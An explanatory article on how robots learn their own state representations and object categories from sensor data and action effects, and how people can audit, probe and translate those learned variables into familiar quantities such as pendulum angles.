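# Auditing the state representations that robots learn without human-defined categories

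## What does it mean for a robot to learn its own states and categories?

In state representation learning, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a robot builds a compact description of its situation from its sensor readings and actions, then uses that description instead of the raw data to choose what to do. A colour image 240 pixels on a side holds 172,800 numbers, while moving a cup may depend on only three, the cup's coordinates in space. Engineers long decided by hand which quantities to track. With a learned description, training a neural network produces the numbers, and nobody specifies in advance what each one stands for or which objects count as the same kind of thing. People who later have to trust the robot must therefore work out what its numbers represent, which they did not have to do with the older designs.

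### Specified states and learned states

An engineer who wants to track a cart on a rail describes its state with two numbers, position and velocity, and might estimate them with a Kalman filter, a standard method that repeats two steps. The filter first predicts the cart's next state. If the cart was at 2.0 metres and moving at 0.5 metres per second, it should be at 2.05 metres a tenth of a second later. The filter then corrects this prediction using a sensor reading. If the rangefinder reads 2.09 metres, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, and it moves further the more precise the sensor is relative to the prediction. The estimates can be wrong, but it is always clear what they are estimates of. The second number enters the equations as a velocity, so anyone with a tape measure and a stopwatch can check it.

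No one specifies in advance what each part of a learned state represents. *State Representation Learning for Control* (Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) describes how such a state is produced. The *observation*, o, is what the robot's sensors deliver at one moment, such as a camera image or a force reading. The *encoder*, φ, is the learned function that turns observations into the *learned state*, s = φ(o₁, …, oₜ), the set of numbers or codes with which the robot summarises its situation. Papers usually call this the latent state. The world also has a true state, but the training never uses it. In one early system that the review describes, an encoder compressed raw images of a real pole into two numbers, and a controller learned to balance the pole from them. The training did not require either number to be the pole's angle.

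The encoder often takes a history of observations because a single one is seldom enough. A photograph of a rolling ball, for example, does not show its speed. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the two usual remedies, which are feeding in the last several frames together or using a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. Some designs fall between engineer-defined and learned states. Deep Variational Bayes Filters, which Lesort and colleagues class as an extension of the Kalman filter, learn the state variables that an engineer would specify for an ordinary Kalman filter.

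The *policy*, the function that chooses the robot's actions, uses the learned state. So does a *world model*, which joins an encoder to a learned rule that predicts the next learned state from the current one and an action. This lets the robot predict the results of actions before taking them. DreamerV3, which *StarWM* (2026) uses as its representative example of a world model that reconstructs its input images, trains its policy on sequences of these predictions. If the learned state omits a distinction, that distinction is therefore missing both from the sequences the policy trains on and from the information it uses to choose actions.

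### What each training signal keeps and discards

Training adjusts an encoder to reduce an error, and the choice of error largely determines which details the learned state keeps. One option is to measure how accurately a second network, the decoder, can reconstruct the image from that state, usually pixel by pixel. The state then tends to keep whatever fills many pixels and varies a lot, whether or not it matters. For example, it can retain a patterned tablecloth and omit a loose screw. *TaskSense* (2026) points to this weakness, noting that performance degrades substantially when scenes are cluttered or the relevant objects take up little of the image. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) tested an alternative without a decoder in small-scale experiments. This method matched Dreamer, the family to which DreamerV3 belongs, on plain scenes and did substantially better once the experimenters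 added distractors or natural video in the background.

A second approach predicts the next learned state from the current one and the action, without reconstructing the observation. The encoder can then discard details it cannot predict, such as flicker or fine texture, but it can also discard too much. If it outputs the same numbers for every observation, prediction is perfect but the state is useless, a failure researchers call collapse. Designers guard against collapse by adding terms to the training objective. Contrastive training, for instance, requires the model to distinguish the true next state from a set of wrong ones.

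Partial collapse is harder to notice. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) collects reports on several reconstruction-free systems in which researchers later trained a decoder to see what information the state still held. The decoders failed to recover background texture in some cases, the gripper's orientation over long predictions in another, and the arrangement of the foreground in scenes with a static background. A robot that handles objects can do without background texture, but it may well need the other two.

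A toy experiment in the same paper shows the trade-off. Each observation is a list of 102 numbers. Two of them form a signal that shifts by exactly the amount of the action at every step, and the other 100 are fresh random noise. Scardecchia and Yang trained encoders on reconstruction alone, on contrastive prediction alone, and on both, then froze them and measured what could be decoded from a learned state of 100 numbers. Reconstruction did not favour the signal, because all 102 numbers vary by about the same amount. It recovered the signal only when the state was nearly as large as the observation, and its states were no easier to predict than the raw data. Contrastive prediction cut the errors on the signal and on the next state by two orders of magnitude, but its states retained too little to reconstruct the observation well. The combination reconstructed the observation nearly as well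 as reconstruction alone, with a next-state error almost 50 times lower. The toy world is a limited model of a kitchen or a factory, because everything unpredictable in it is worthless by construction, while in a real room some unpredictable things matter, such as a child walking in.

Reward, the score that measures how well the robot is doing at a task, provides a third signal. One method, which Lesort and colleagues call the causality prior, finds two moments at which the same action brought different rewards and pushes their learned states apart. Another, bisimulation, places situations close together when their rewards and likely futures are alike. Both tie the state to the task. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), changing the reward from one that depended on two coordinates, x and y, to one that depended on x alone made the bisimulation state much less sensitive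 to y, which would make it less useful to a robot that later needed y. Reward does not always have such a strong influence. In the navigation task of *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), the error in predicting reward fell almost to zero early in training, and reward had a negligible influence on the learned state beyond what predicting transitions already supplied.

The last main signal is the effect of the robot's own actions. The network may predict what an action will change, or it may infer from two successive states which action came between them (an inverse model). Either way, the state tends to keep what the robot can move and drop the rest. Lesort and colleagues discuss a curiosity-driven system of this sort whose training gives no incentive to encode features that the agent's actions do not affect, such as changes in lighting or distractor objects. Some robots then sort objects by these effects.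 But if the arm is visible to the camera, an inverse model may be able to identify the action from the arm's movement alone, and the state could then omit the object on the table without any rise in the error.

Many systems combine several training signals, and Lesort and colleagues advise builders to include as many as the data allow. They leave open how much weight each should get, which seems to depend on what the state is for. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that a robot's policy improved more when the world model kept its decoder, although an earlier system, LeWorldModel, had planned better without one. The later paper suggests that these results are compatible because planning may benefit from a compact, abstract state and policy learning from a richer one. The comparison does not test this conjecture, but if it is right,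 no training signal is best for every robot.

### To categorise is to merge

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, distinguishes discrimination from identification. Discrimination is judging whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different they are. Identification is giving the same response to a whole class of inputs, treating them as equivalent in some respect. Someone who calls two animals "horse" may see that one is larger, but ignores that difference when putting them in the same category.

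An encoder can map different physical situations to the same learned state. If a robot arm can only push, and a red cube and a blue cube have the same size, weight and surface, the same push slides both cubes the same distance. An encoder trained only to predict the result of a push can therefore give the two cubes the same learned state whenever they are at the same spot. The *fibre* of a learned state s is the set of all physical situations x for which φ(h(x)) = s, where h represents the sensors, which turn a situation into an observation, and φ is the encoder. In this example, the fibre of "cube at 20 centimetres" contains the red cube, the blue cube and an otherwise identical green cube at that position, in bright or dim light.

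Changing the training signal changes the fibres, the sets of observations that the encoder maps to the same state. Training the encoder to reconstruct the image encourages it to separate red cubes from blue ones, and so does rewarding the robot for putting red cubes in a red box. But training can't recover a difference that the camera doesn't record. If a black and white camera shows both paints as the same grey, the cubes look identical in the observation, and no encoder that works from that observation can distinguish them.

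When states are made of continuous numbers, two situations rarely receive exactly the same values. The cubes might differ only in the fourth decimal place of one number. That still counts as a merge if nothing downstream responds to so small a difference, so people have to look for nearly identical states as well as identical ones.

Merging also makes a state useful. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, for which the colour of the buildings is irrelevant but the status of the traffic lights is essential. They note that too much information in a state slows learning, while too little keeps the robot from ever reaching the best policy. Whether colour matters in their example depends on which object has it. If only the red cubes leaked acid when pushed, the merge that made learning easy would hide that danger.

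### What people still choose

A robot without human-defined categories still depends on human decisions. People choose its sensors, which determine what differences can reach the encoder. They also choose its actions, and an arm that only pushes objects will never learn which ones float. A robot that explores too little of its surroundings may never encounter the situations that would have shown two things to be different. People choose the training signal too, and *StarWM* notes that what counts as relevant "depends on the chosen objective". In Scardecchia and Yang's combined training, this choice is a single number between 0 and 1 that weighs prediction against reconstruction.

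The size of the network and of the state also affects which distinctions a robot learns. A small state forces the robot to merge some situations, while a larger one allows distinctions that nobody asked for and that may have no counterpart in the task. Lesort and colleagues found that most of the systems they reviewed set the number of state variables by trial and error, often higher than the problem requires, such as six for a simulated arm with two joints. An automatic procedure might not do better, because a larger state makes almost any training error easier to reduce, so the procedure would tend to overestimate the size needed.

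### Where the question came from

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, asked how little a designer needs to supply. They simulated a robot in a room six metres by four. Its learning program received a list of 29 numbers and could send out two. The sensors and effectors were "uninterpreted" because the program started with no information about what the sensors measured or what the motor signals did. Of the 29 numbers, 24 came from sensors that measured the distance to the nearest object in 24 directions, though one of these sensors was broken and always returned 0.2. Another number was the battery voltage, and the last four were a compass. The two outputs drove the right and left treads.

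For five simulated minutes, the program sent random commands, each lasting one second, and recorded 3,000 sets of readings. It then compared every pair of sensors by how much their values differed from moment to moment and how much the overall distributions of those values differed. Sensors that were close on both measures counted as similar, and sensors linked by a chain of similar ones were grouped together, even if they were on opposite sides of the ring. This put the 23 working distance sensors in one group and left the broken sensor, the battery and each of the four compass elements on their own. A further step laid the group out in two dimensions and recovered the ring, with a gap at the broken sensor. A person would sort most of the hardware the same way, but would group the four compass elements together.

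Later stages of the program learned variables it could use for steering and reduced the room to a finite set of "views", 12 in one exploration. Pierce and Kuipers point out that the variables are based on the general notion of a local minimum and that "distance to wall" is a concept only for the robot's designer. They also discuss the case in which several states of the robot lead to the same view; those states form a fibre. The simulated world was static and the main robot's sensors had no noise. *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* (Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, 2001) later described the achievement as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem. In a 1997 footnote that remains relevant, Pierce and Kuipers remark that an opaque method such as a neural network could conceivably learn such a model without teaching people anything about perception.

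Philosophers and cognitive scientists had approached the matter by asking how symbols get their meaning. In "The Symbol Grounding Problem," Harnad asks how the symbols inside a machine can mean something to the machine, when their meaning seems to exist only in the heads of its users. He compares the machine to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. He proposes tying elementary symbols to learned detectors that pick out categories from sensory input.

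In *Robot Baby 2001*, Cohen, Oates and colleagues took up the engineering question of how programs could learn what their representations mean. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, they counted a representation as meaningful if it reliably indicates some condition in the world and the robot's actions depend on that indication. Their wheeled robot sampled its sensors ten times a second, and an algorithm grouped stretches of experience, such as passing an object or crashing into one, by how similarly the sensor readings changed over time. The groups agreed closely with those of a human judge. Cohen and colleagues observe that communication would otherwise have been hard, because the robot would have sorted its experience in ways unfamiliar to people. However, humans had cut the recording into episodes by hand before the algorithm grouped them, which makes the agreement less surprising.

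By the time Lesort and colleagues published their 2018 review, neural encoders had become the usual tool and the problem of checking them was openly acknowledged. They state that a given task has no unique correct representation and that there is no "easy nor certified way" to validate a learned one. The most common test is whether a robot can learn a task from the state. This test is resource-intensive and unstable, and passing it does not show which distinctions the state contains. Lesort and colleagues define interpretability as a person's ability to link a change in the representation to a change in the environment and to know why the representation was sensitive to it.

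### What an audit asks

An *audit* is a check, by people who did not design the representation, of what it keeps, what it merges and what the robot uses. To find what it keeps, auditors usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a known quantity from the learned state after the representation has been trained. If a probe can predict the colour of a cube it has never seen before from the learned state alone, the state keeps colour. To find what the representation merges, auditors can compare the learned states for situations that differ in one respect, but this only tests differences that somebody thought to try. To find what the robot uses, they make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the learned state, and check whether predictions or actions change with it. Suppose the encoder was trained by reconstruction and the policy was trained only to push. A probe may then predict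 red or blue without a mistake, even though swapping the two in the learned state changes none of the pushes. An auditor who used only the probe would wrongly report that the robot acts on colour.

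## How does a robot sort objects by what its actions do to them?

Some robots group objects by what happens when they poke, push or stack them. Two objects fall into the same category if the same actions have the same effects on them, however different they look. The robot usually records each category as a *symbol*, a discrete code that it assigns to an object, a relation or an effect. Symbols suit an audit because people can go through them one by one. A two-bit code, for example, has only four possible values, whereas a state made of continuous numbers has too many to check this way.

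### Four codes for five kinds of object

In *DeepSym* (2020, revised 2022), Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues simulated a robot arm at a table, with an overhead camera that measured distance, so its images showed shape but no colour. The objects were balls, cubes, rectangular cups, upright cylinders and cylinders lying on their sides, ten of each, between 10 and 20 centimetres across. The arm could poke an object from the front, side or top. For each poke, the system stored the object's depth image, the action and the effect, which it recorded as four numbers: the object's movement along the two axes of the image, its change in depth, and the change in force at the robot's wrist.

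A neural network then learned to predict the effect. Its encoder φ turns the depth image o into a code of a few bits. Its decoder g receives the code and the action a, but never the image, and outputs a predicted effect. Training minimises the squared error

L = Σᵢ ½ (g(φ(oᵢ), aᵢ) − eᵢ)²

where eᵢ is the effect that the robot observed in interaction i. Whatever the decoder knows about the object has to come through the bits. Two bits allow only four codes, so the error is lowest when objects that react alike share a code. Nothing in the loss refers to object types or rewards the network for reproducing the image.

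Ahmetoglu and colleagues chose the number of bits by search. They trained the network five times with one bit, five times with two, and so on, adding bits as long as a one-sided Welch's t-test showed that the prediction error had fallen. The search stopped at two bits. They concede that so many training runs make the method inefficient. Relying on average error is also a drawback for safety, because the search may not add a bit for a difference between objects that affects only a few interactions, however much those interactions matter.

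The table below gives the share of each object type that received each code, in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

| Object type | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cube | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Upright cylinder | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lying cylinder | 0.4 | 3.1 | 93.0 | 3.4 |
| Cup | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Cubes and upright cylinders share a code because they respond similarly to all three pokes, even though one looks square from above and the other round. The codes don't reflect size either, because size has little effect on the result of a poke.

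For comparison, Ahmetoglu and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reproduces it, with the same two bits. It failed to separate the five object types, since all of them had the same most common code, which it gave to 37.4% of the cubes and 86.5% of the cups. Two bits are very few for reproducing an image, and a larger autoencoder might have separated the types. The result shows that when bits are scarce, a network trained to predict effects uses them to encode differences that change what the arm's actions do, and one trained to reproduce images does not.

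Another method used for comparison also predicted effects, but its code took continuous values, which a standard clustering algorithm then divided into four groups. This method put 88.3% of objects in the correct category, compared with 98.5% for the two-bit code. An object counts as correct if it gets the code that its type usually gets, so cubes and upright cylinders can share a code and both be correct. If a person named each code after a single type, one of those two types would always get the wrong name, and the two-bit code would score about 79%.

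The clustering also varied much more from run to run. On average it put 13.8% of the cups in with the cubes, with a standard deviation of 32.5 percentage points. That spread suggests it handled cups well in most runs and misplaced nearly all of them in one or two. Someone auditing a particular robot is examining one trained network, so they can't rely much on an average over ten.

### New actions bring new distinctions

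In a later training stage, the arm could also release one object on top of another. A new encoder received the depth images of both objects, and the decoder received this encoder's output and each object's existing two-bit code. The same search selected one additional bit for the pair. When the lower object was a cup, this bit was 1 if the cup was larger than the object above it. A ball drops into a larger cup but rests on the rim of a smaller one, so the effect now depended on their relative size. After the poking stage, an auditor could have correctly reported that the robot ignored size, but that report would have been out of date once the robot learned to stack.

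The new bit also switched to 1 when the upper object was a cup below a certain size. To find out why, Ahmetoglu and colleagues checked the exploration data and saw that the lower object hardly moved when the arm released a small cup onto it. The bit encodes this regularity as well, so it carries two unrelated facts. The decoder can distinguish them because it also has the codes for the two objects, but a person who labelled the bit only "larger than" would misread it whenever a small cup was on top.

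A sliding puzzle shows more clearly what an action-based code can leave out. Ahmetoglu and colleagues trained the same kind of network, with 13 bits, on images of a three-by-three board of handwritten digits with one empty cell. A slide changes only the empty cell and a neighbour, so the code did not need to represent the rest of the board. In 41.5% of cases it represented only the position of the empty cell. When the goal was a complete arrangement of the digits, the plans moved the empty cell to the right place without regard to the other tiles, because many boards had the same code as the goal and the planner could not distinguish between them. About nine in ten plans succeeded when judged only on the position of the empty cell.

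The categories that a physical robot forms also depend on its actions. Griffith, Sinapov and colleagues (2011), in *A Behavior–Grounded Approach to Forming Object Categories*, had a humanoid robot drop a small block over an object, then grasp, move, shake, flip and drop the object. The objects were ten containers, such as buckets and baskets, and the same ten turned upside down to serve as non-containers. The robot repeated the sequence 100 times with each object. It grouped the sounds and movements that each behaviour produced, then grouped the objects by how often each kind of outcome occurred. With six behaviours and two senses, the robot sorted the same 20 objects in twelve different ways.

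The sound of flipping objects separated containers from non-containers perfectly, because a block inside a container fell out and hit the table. The sounds of grasping and moving put all 20 objects in one class. The sound of shaking misclassified three containers because their soft materials muffled the rattle of the block. A robot that only shook things and listened would class a wicker basket with the upturned buckets. *Object Categorization in the Sink* (Griffith, Sukhoy and colleagues, 2012) later got a similar division from how objects sound and feel under running water.

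Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) express this dependence mathematically in *From Skills to Symbols*. They define a symbol as a name for both a test τ that the robot can run on its low-level state s and the set of states that pass it, Z = {s : τ(s) = True}, called the grounding set. The grounding set is much like a fibre, because all the states in it count as one. The robot starts with a collection of skills, each of which can begin only in certain states and ends in certain others. Their paper *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* shows that symbols for the preconditions and effects of actions are necessary and sufficient for planning.

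Their example is a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. If it has skills for approaching the key, picking it up, approaching the lock and opening it, four yes-or-no variables are enough: whether it is near the key, whether it holds the key, whether it is next to the lock, and whether the lock is open. The same four are enough whether the robot operates in a small grid or has cameras and a real arm. Their own robot learned a symbol from its sensor data that they could visualise as an open cupboard door. It needed this symbol to work out whether it could pick up the bottle inside. The guarantee covers plans made from the given skills, so whether the bottle is full would get a symbol only if it affected whether some skill could start or where it ended.

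### Inspecting the codes

The simplest inspection is a cross-tabulation, which counts how often each human type receives each code, as in the table above. Griffith and colleagues reduced theirs to a single number, the information gain. It measures how much knowing an object's group reduces uncertainty about its human label:

IG = H(O) − Σᵢ (|Oᵢ| / |O|) H(Oᵢ)

Here O is the whole set of objects, Oᵢ is one of the robot's groups, and H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for an even mix of containers and non-containers and 0 for a group of one kind. The full set of 20 objects has an entropy of 1. Grouping them by the sound of flipping separates the containers from the non-containers and scores 1, while grouping them by the sound of grasping puts them all in one group and scores 0.

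A robot could also score 1 on this measure by putting every object in its own group, because a group of one is always pure. Griffith and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the labels 100 times, with the group sizes fixed, to compute the score expected by chance. With 20 groups of one, the shuffled score would also be 1, so the robot would do no better than chance. Seven of their twelve groupings scored above chance. This baseline does not reveal whether the robot has found a distinction that nobody labelled. If the drop-object sounds had sorted the objects by weight, for instance, the groups would have looked random when compared with the container and non-container labels.

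Decoding the codes into predicted effects lets an auditor examine them without human-defined object types. Ahmetoglu and colleagues fed every combination of code and action to the decoder and recorded its predictions. For single objects, four codes and three pokes give 12 predicted effects. For stacking, two bits for each object and one for the pair give 32. The auditor can look at all 44 and so see every effect the network can predict. To find out whether the predictions are correct, the auditor has to compare them with recorded interactions, where two objects that share a code may behave differently.

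Ahmetoglu and colleagues then turned the stacking predictions into rules. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits, to predict the effect category from each combination of bits. The tree had 24 leaves, where the questions end in a prediction, and an accuracy of 94.8%. Each path from the first question to a leaf is a rule with a probability. In words, one rule is that if the upper object can roll in all directions, the lower one is "pushable and insertable", and the lower one is not larger than the upper, the result is a stack with probability 0.959.

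The accuracy figure is easy to overrate because the effect categories came from the decoder. A tree could match them perfectly and still reproduce every mistake the decoder makes. Ahmetoglu and colleagues also required at least 100 examples in each leaf, so a rare combination of objects cannot get its own rule. The tree groups it under a neighbouring rule, where it lowers the probability only slightly, if at all.

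Planning is a harder test of the rules. Ahmetoglu and colleagues trained the system ten times, kept the model with the most accurate tree, and gave its rules to an existing planning program, which had to plan how to build towers of a given height from a given set of objects. Over 20 random problems, the program found a feasible plan in 95% and the arm carried it out successfully in 70%. With rules from the clustered continuous code, the figures were 25% and 15%, mainly because that system misclassified cups. The sample is small, with each problem accounting for five percentage points, and the results don't show how a typical model would have done, because only the best of the ten was used.

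In a further 25 runs of each task, the robot built a tower four objects high in 88% of runs and nested all four objects, to a height of one, in 32%. In eight of the nesting runs the plan was wrong, and most planning errors arose because the encoder misjudged a pair of objects. In another nine the plan was right but its execution failed.

Under the rules, nesting had a 68% chance of success. Ahmetoglu and colleagues compare the implied failure rate of 32% with the 36% of runs (nine of 25) that failed in execution, and conclude that the system partly captures the uncertainty of its world. But only 17 runs had a correct plan to execute, so the failure rate among those was 53%. With so few runs, chance may explain some of the gap between 32% and 53%. Even so, the probability in a rule applies only when the encoder has represented the objects correctly, so an auditor should not treat it as the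 probability that the robot will succeed.

### The names come from people

Ahmetoglu and colleagues, not the robots described so far, supplied names like "rollable" or "container" after looking at the groups. These names can imply more than the evidence supports. For example, the researchers describe the code for cups as "pushable and insertable", but when the network learned that code, the arm had only poked objects and had not yet put anything inside a cup. The poke from above may have distinguished cups, because a finger goes into an open cup but stops on top of a cube. If so, "lets a finger in from above" would be a safer description.

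The codes also have no fixed meaning across training runs. Balls might get (0, 0) in one run and (1, 1) in the next, so to average over ten runs Ahmetoglu and colleagues used the human-defined types to rename the codes, giving (0, 0) to whichever code held most of the balls, (0, 1) to the one with most of the cubes, and so on. This can mislead a reader who uses the table to interpret the learned rules. In the stacking rule quoted earlier, the upper object has the code (1, 0), which they translate as "rollable in all directions", but in the table (1, 0) belongs to cylinders lying on their sides. Presumably the rule uses the original codes of one trained model and the table uses the renamed ones. An auditor therefore has to redo the cross-tabulation for the network whose rules they are inspecting. The problem is harder with continuous learned variables, because they can be rescaled and mixed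 as well as reordered.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues added predicates to the planning vocabulary by hand for the height of the tower and the number of objects in it. They also set the threshold on the change in depth that decided whether an effect counted as stacking or inserting. They explain that their planner worked better without numerical effects, and that they could otherwise have done without these additions. The 70% result therefore depends on both the learned codes and a human definition of a tower.

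Even the choice of training technique affects the groups. Networks learn through small adjustments, which a hard switch between 0 and 1 does not allow, so designers need a workaround. Ahmetoglu and colleagues used a smooth, noisy substitute called Gumbel-Sigmoid. With a common alternative, the straight-through estimator, the share of lying cylinders in their usual category fell from 93.0% to 74.7%, and about one in six were grouped with the balls.

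A robot's grouping can sometimes describe an object better than the human label does. One of Griffith and colleagues' non-containers, an upturned metal object, had a lip about two centimetres high that sometimes caught the block and carried it along. The robot, which sorted objects by movement, grouped it with the containers. This counted as an error in the cross-tabulation, although the grouping was reasonable for the purpose of carrying a block. Griffith and colleagues combined the twelve groupings into the one that agreed best with all of them, and it matched the human labels for 19 of the 20 objects. When they shuffled the order of the data and repeated the procedure 100 times, only 62 repetitions gave the same grouping. Objects that behaved partly like containers, as this one did, tended to switch groups. An auditor who trains the system only once would see a clean boundary between the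 groups and could not tell that it changes between repetitions.

*Unsupervised, Bottom-up Category Discovery for Symbol Grounding with a Curious Robot* (Henry and Kennington, 2024) illustrates a risk of explaining errors after the fact. A small tabletop robot called Cozmo made 300 moves in a pen with a toy cat and a toy elephant, favouring moves that were still improving its predictions of what it would see. Its categories were regions of its possible movements, such as a range of turning angles combined with a range of distances. When a region held too many observations, the program split it where the images within each part would be most alike.

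Each of the two main experiments ended with 16 categories. Henry and Kennington checked whether these were distinct enough for people to attach words to them by training a classifier for each category and testing it on examples left out of its training. The classifiers picked the right category in 5 of 16 cases with one set of vision models and in 6 of 16 with another, compared with the 1 in 16 expected from guessing.

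Henry and Kennington then went through the 21 misses by hand and attributed 14 to categories that looked alike, four to the software that finds objects in the image, and three to categories that were still forming. Each explanation is plausible, since 16 regions for two toys and a white background are bound to overlap. But together they explain away every miss, and Henry and Kennington assigned them after seeing the predictions. Similarity also may not fully explain why a single category received eight of the 16 predictions in one experiment and nine in the other. The test would have been stronger if people had marked which regions looked alike before seeing the classifiers' answers.

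### Learned from effects, assigned from looks

In DeepSym, effects shape the categories only during training. After that, the encoder assigns a code from the image, before the arm has touched anything. Griffith and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict categories from depth images. They trained it on their 20 objects, using the robot's own combined grouping as the labels, and it correctly classified 29 of 30 new objects. The new objects were 15 containers, each shown upright and upside down, so a visible hollow was an excellent clue. The method would fail on an object that looks like one category but behaves like another.

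Kilic, Kartal and colleagues (2026) tested such objects in *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction*. Their network also learns its own categories of action. One encoder turns a depth image into three bits, and another turns the path of the arm's joints into five. The decoder predicts how the object's position, the force at the wrist and the contact in the gripper will change throughout the movement. In the first stage of training, the network predicted only force and contact, using fewer action bits, which was enough to tell pushing from lifting. In the second, it also predicted position and used all the bits, which separated the directions.

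The actions are less of a discovery than the title suggests, because the researchers programmed the two used in all 5,000 simulated interactions, a push and a pick-and-place that each moved the object 20 centimetres. The 32 possible action codes subdivide these two actions. Using 32 codes, or five bits, was a compromise, since six bits gave slightly smaller planning errors but made planning slower.

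Kilic and colleagues trained the network on a ball, a cube and a long block in three orientations, then showed it new shapes. The encoder used an image to give a torus (a doughnut-shaped ring) the code of a ball, although a torus lying flat does not roll freely when the arm pushes it. They then had the arm handle each new object three times, and the system chose the existing object code for which the decoder's predictions best matched what happened. This gave the torus the code of the cube. A T-shaped block also changed category, from one orientation of the long block to another that the gripper has to grasp differently. The robot stacked these two objects significantly more often with the codes chosen by effect than with the codes chosen by image. The evidence that it also moved them across the table better was weaker, with a p-value of 0.05.

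An auditor can use the same procedure as a check, by handling a few objects and seeing whether each one behaves as its code predicts. The auditor would need to add an error threshold above which the system reports that no code fits, because the system of Kilic and colleagues always chooses the code with the smallest error. The check also covers only the effects that the robot records. An open tin of paint that moved and felt like a cube in three trials would get the cube's code even if the paint had spilled.

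## Can machine-found variables be translated into ones people know?

An auditor can't list every possible value of a state made of continuous numbers, as they could with a two-bit code, but can try to translate the state into familiar variables, for instance by showing that one number is an angle and another a speed. Pendulums make a good test because people already know which variables describe them. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on videos of pendulums and other moving objects to find out how many variables each motion needs and what those variables might be. Their system learns only from video, so it can't push a pendulum to see what happens, as a robot could.

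### Counting the variables

In the first of the method's two stages, a network receives two consecutive video frames, each 128 pixels square, and predicts what comes next. To do this, it compresses the frames into a learned state of 64 numbers in one version and 8,192 in another, still many more than the motion requires. A swinging pendulum's angle and angular velocity determine everything that changes in the picture, so its states lie on a curved two-dimensional surface inside the 64-dimensional space. The dimension of that surface is the *intrinsic dimension*, the smallest number of variables that fully describes the motion.

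Chen and colleagues estimated it with the Levina-Bickel algorithm, which looks at how crowded the neighbourhood of each state is. On a line, doubling the radius of a neighbourhood doubles the number of points inside it. On a surface the number goes up four times, and in d dimensions 2ᵈ times. For a state x, let Tⱼ(x) be the distance to its j-th nearest neighbour, and let k be the number of neighbours considered. The estimate at x is

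d(x) = [ (1 / (k − 1)) Σⱼ log (Tₖ(x) / Tⱼ(x)) ]⁻¹

where j runs from 1 to k − 1. The bracket holds the average logarithm of how much farther away the k-th neighbour is than the nearer ones. In d dimensions this average is about 1/d, so its reciprocal is about d. An average of 0.5, for example, indicates two dimensions. The algorithm then averages the estimates over all the states.

In the second stage, another network compresses the large state into exactly that many numbers, which Chen and colleagues call *neural state variables*, and learns to rebuild the large state from them. When a single network is given a smaller and smaller state instead, its reconstructions start to deteriorate before the state reaches the right size.

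Estimates of how many state variables a system has are rarely whole numbers. The 2021 preprint *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, by Chen and colleagues, rounds them to even integers because positions and velocities come in pairs. This use of prior knowledge about mechanics changes the results. The appendix gives raw estimates of 4.71 for a rigid double pendulum, 4.89 for a swing stick (a desk toy with two linked arms) and 5.34 for a double pendulum whose first arm is a spring. Ordinary rounding would give 5 for all three, while rounding to the nearest even number gives the correct values of 4, 4 and 6.

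The rule doesn't hold for every system. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) found in a follow-up study, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, that three variables describe fluid flow past a cylinder, in agreement with earlier mathematical analysis.

The counts also depend on the training. In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) reran the original method on the same nine sets of videos as a baseline for their own method.

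| System | Known number | Chen and colleagues | Rerun by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | 3.86 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 8 (rounded) | 4.29 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 (rounded) | 5.05 |
| Fire | unknown | 24 (rounded) | 10.39 |

The rounded figures come from a press release by Columbia Engineering (2022), the school where the team worked. Even after rounding, the rerun would give the elastic pendulum four variables when it needs six, and a continuous encoder with only four numbers would have to represent some physically different situations identically. The counts differ most for the fire, at 24 and about 10, and nobody knows the right answer. An auditor could use the count as a rough guide to how large a state should be, but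 the disagreement is too wide for it to show that a state has room for everything that matters.

### From the found variables to familiar ones

To see what the neural state variables contained, Chen and colleagues trained a regression model as a probe to predict physical quantities from them, using 30% of the labels. For the single pendulum, the preprint reports an average error of 6.15 degrees in the angle, compared with 19.99 degrees for a baseline that used principal component analysis. This method compresses the large state to the same number of variables by keeping the directions in which it varies most. For the rigid double pendulum, the error from the neural state variables was about 10 degrees for each arm.

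The elastic pendulum is harder. The errors from its six variables were 7.85 and 14.11 degrees for the two angles, about half those of the better baseline. For the angular velocity of the second arm, the error was 163 degrees per second, compared with 397 for the baseline. The variables clearly hold information about these quantities, but they don't yield precise measurements. The first-stage network was far more accurate on the single pendulum, where the angle in its predicted images was off by only 0.22 degrees. Compression to two numbers may have lost some of that precision, or the regression may have failed to extract it, and we can't tell which from the error alone. Even a low error would not show that a robot uses the angle, because testing that requires a different kind of control.

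The variables were harder to translate individually. According to Columbia Engineering, two of the four variables for the double pendulum loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with linear and angular velocities, kinetic and potential energy, and various combinations of known quantities, but Chen said that "nothing seemed to match perfectly". The team was still confident that the four variables were valid as a set because they gave good predictions. Each time the researchers restarted the training, they got the same number of variables but different ones.

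Kramer points out in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary on the journal article, that the discovered variables have no units and that an expert in the application still has to give them meaning. The expert has to do this again for every trained network, as with the two-bit codes.

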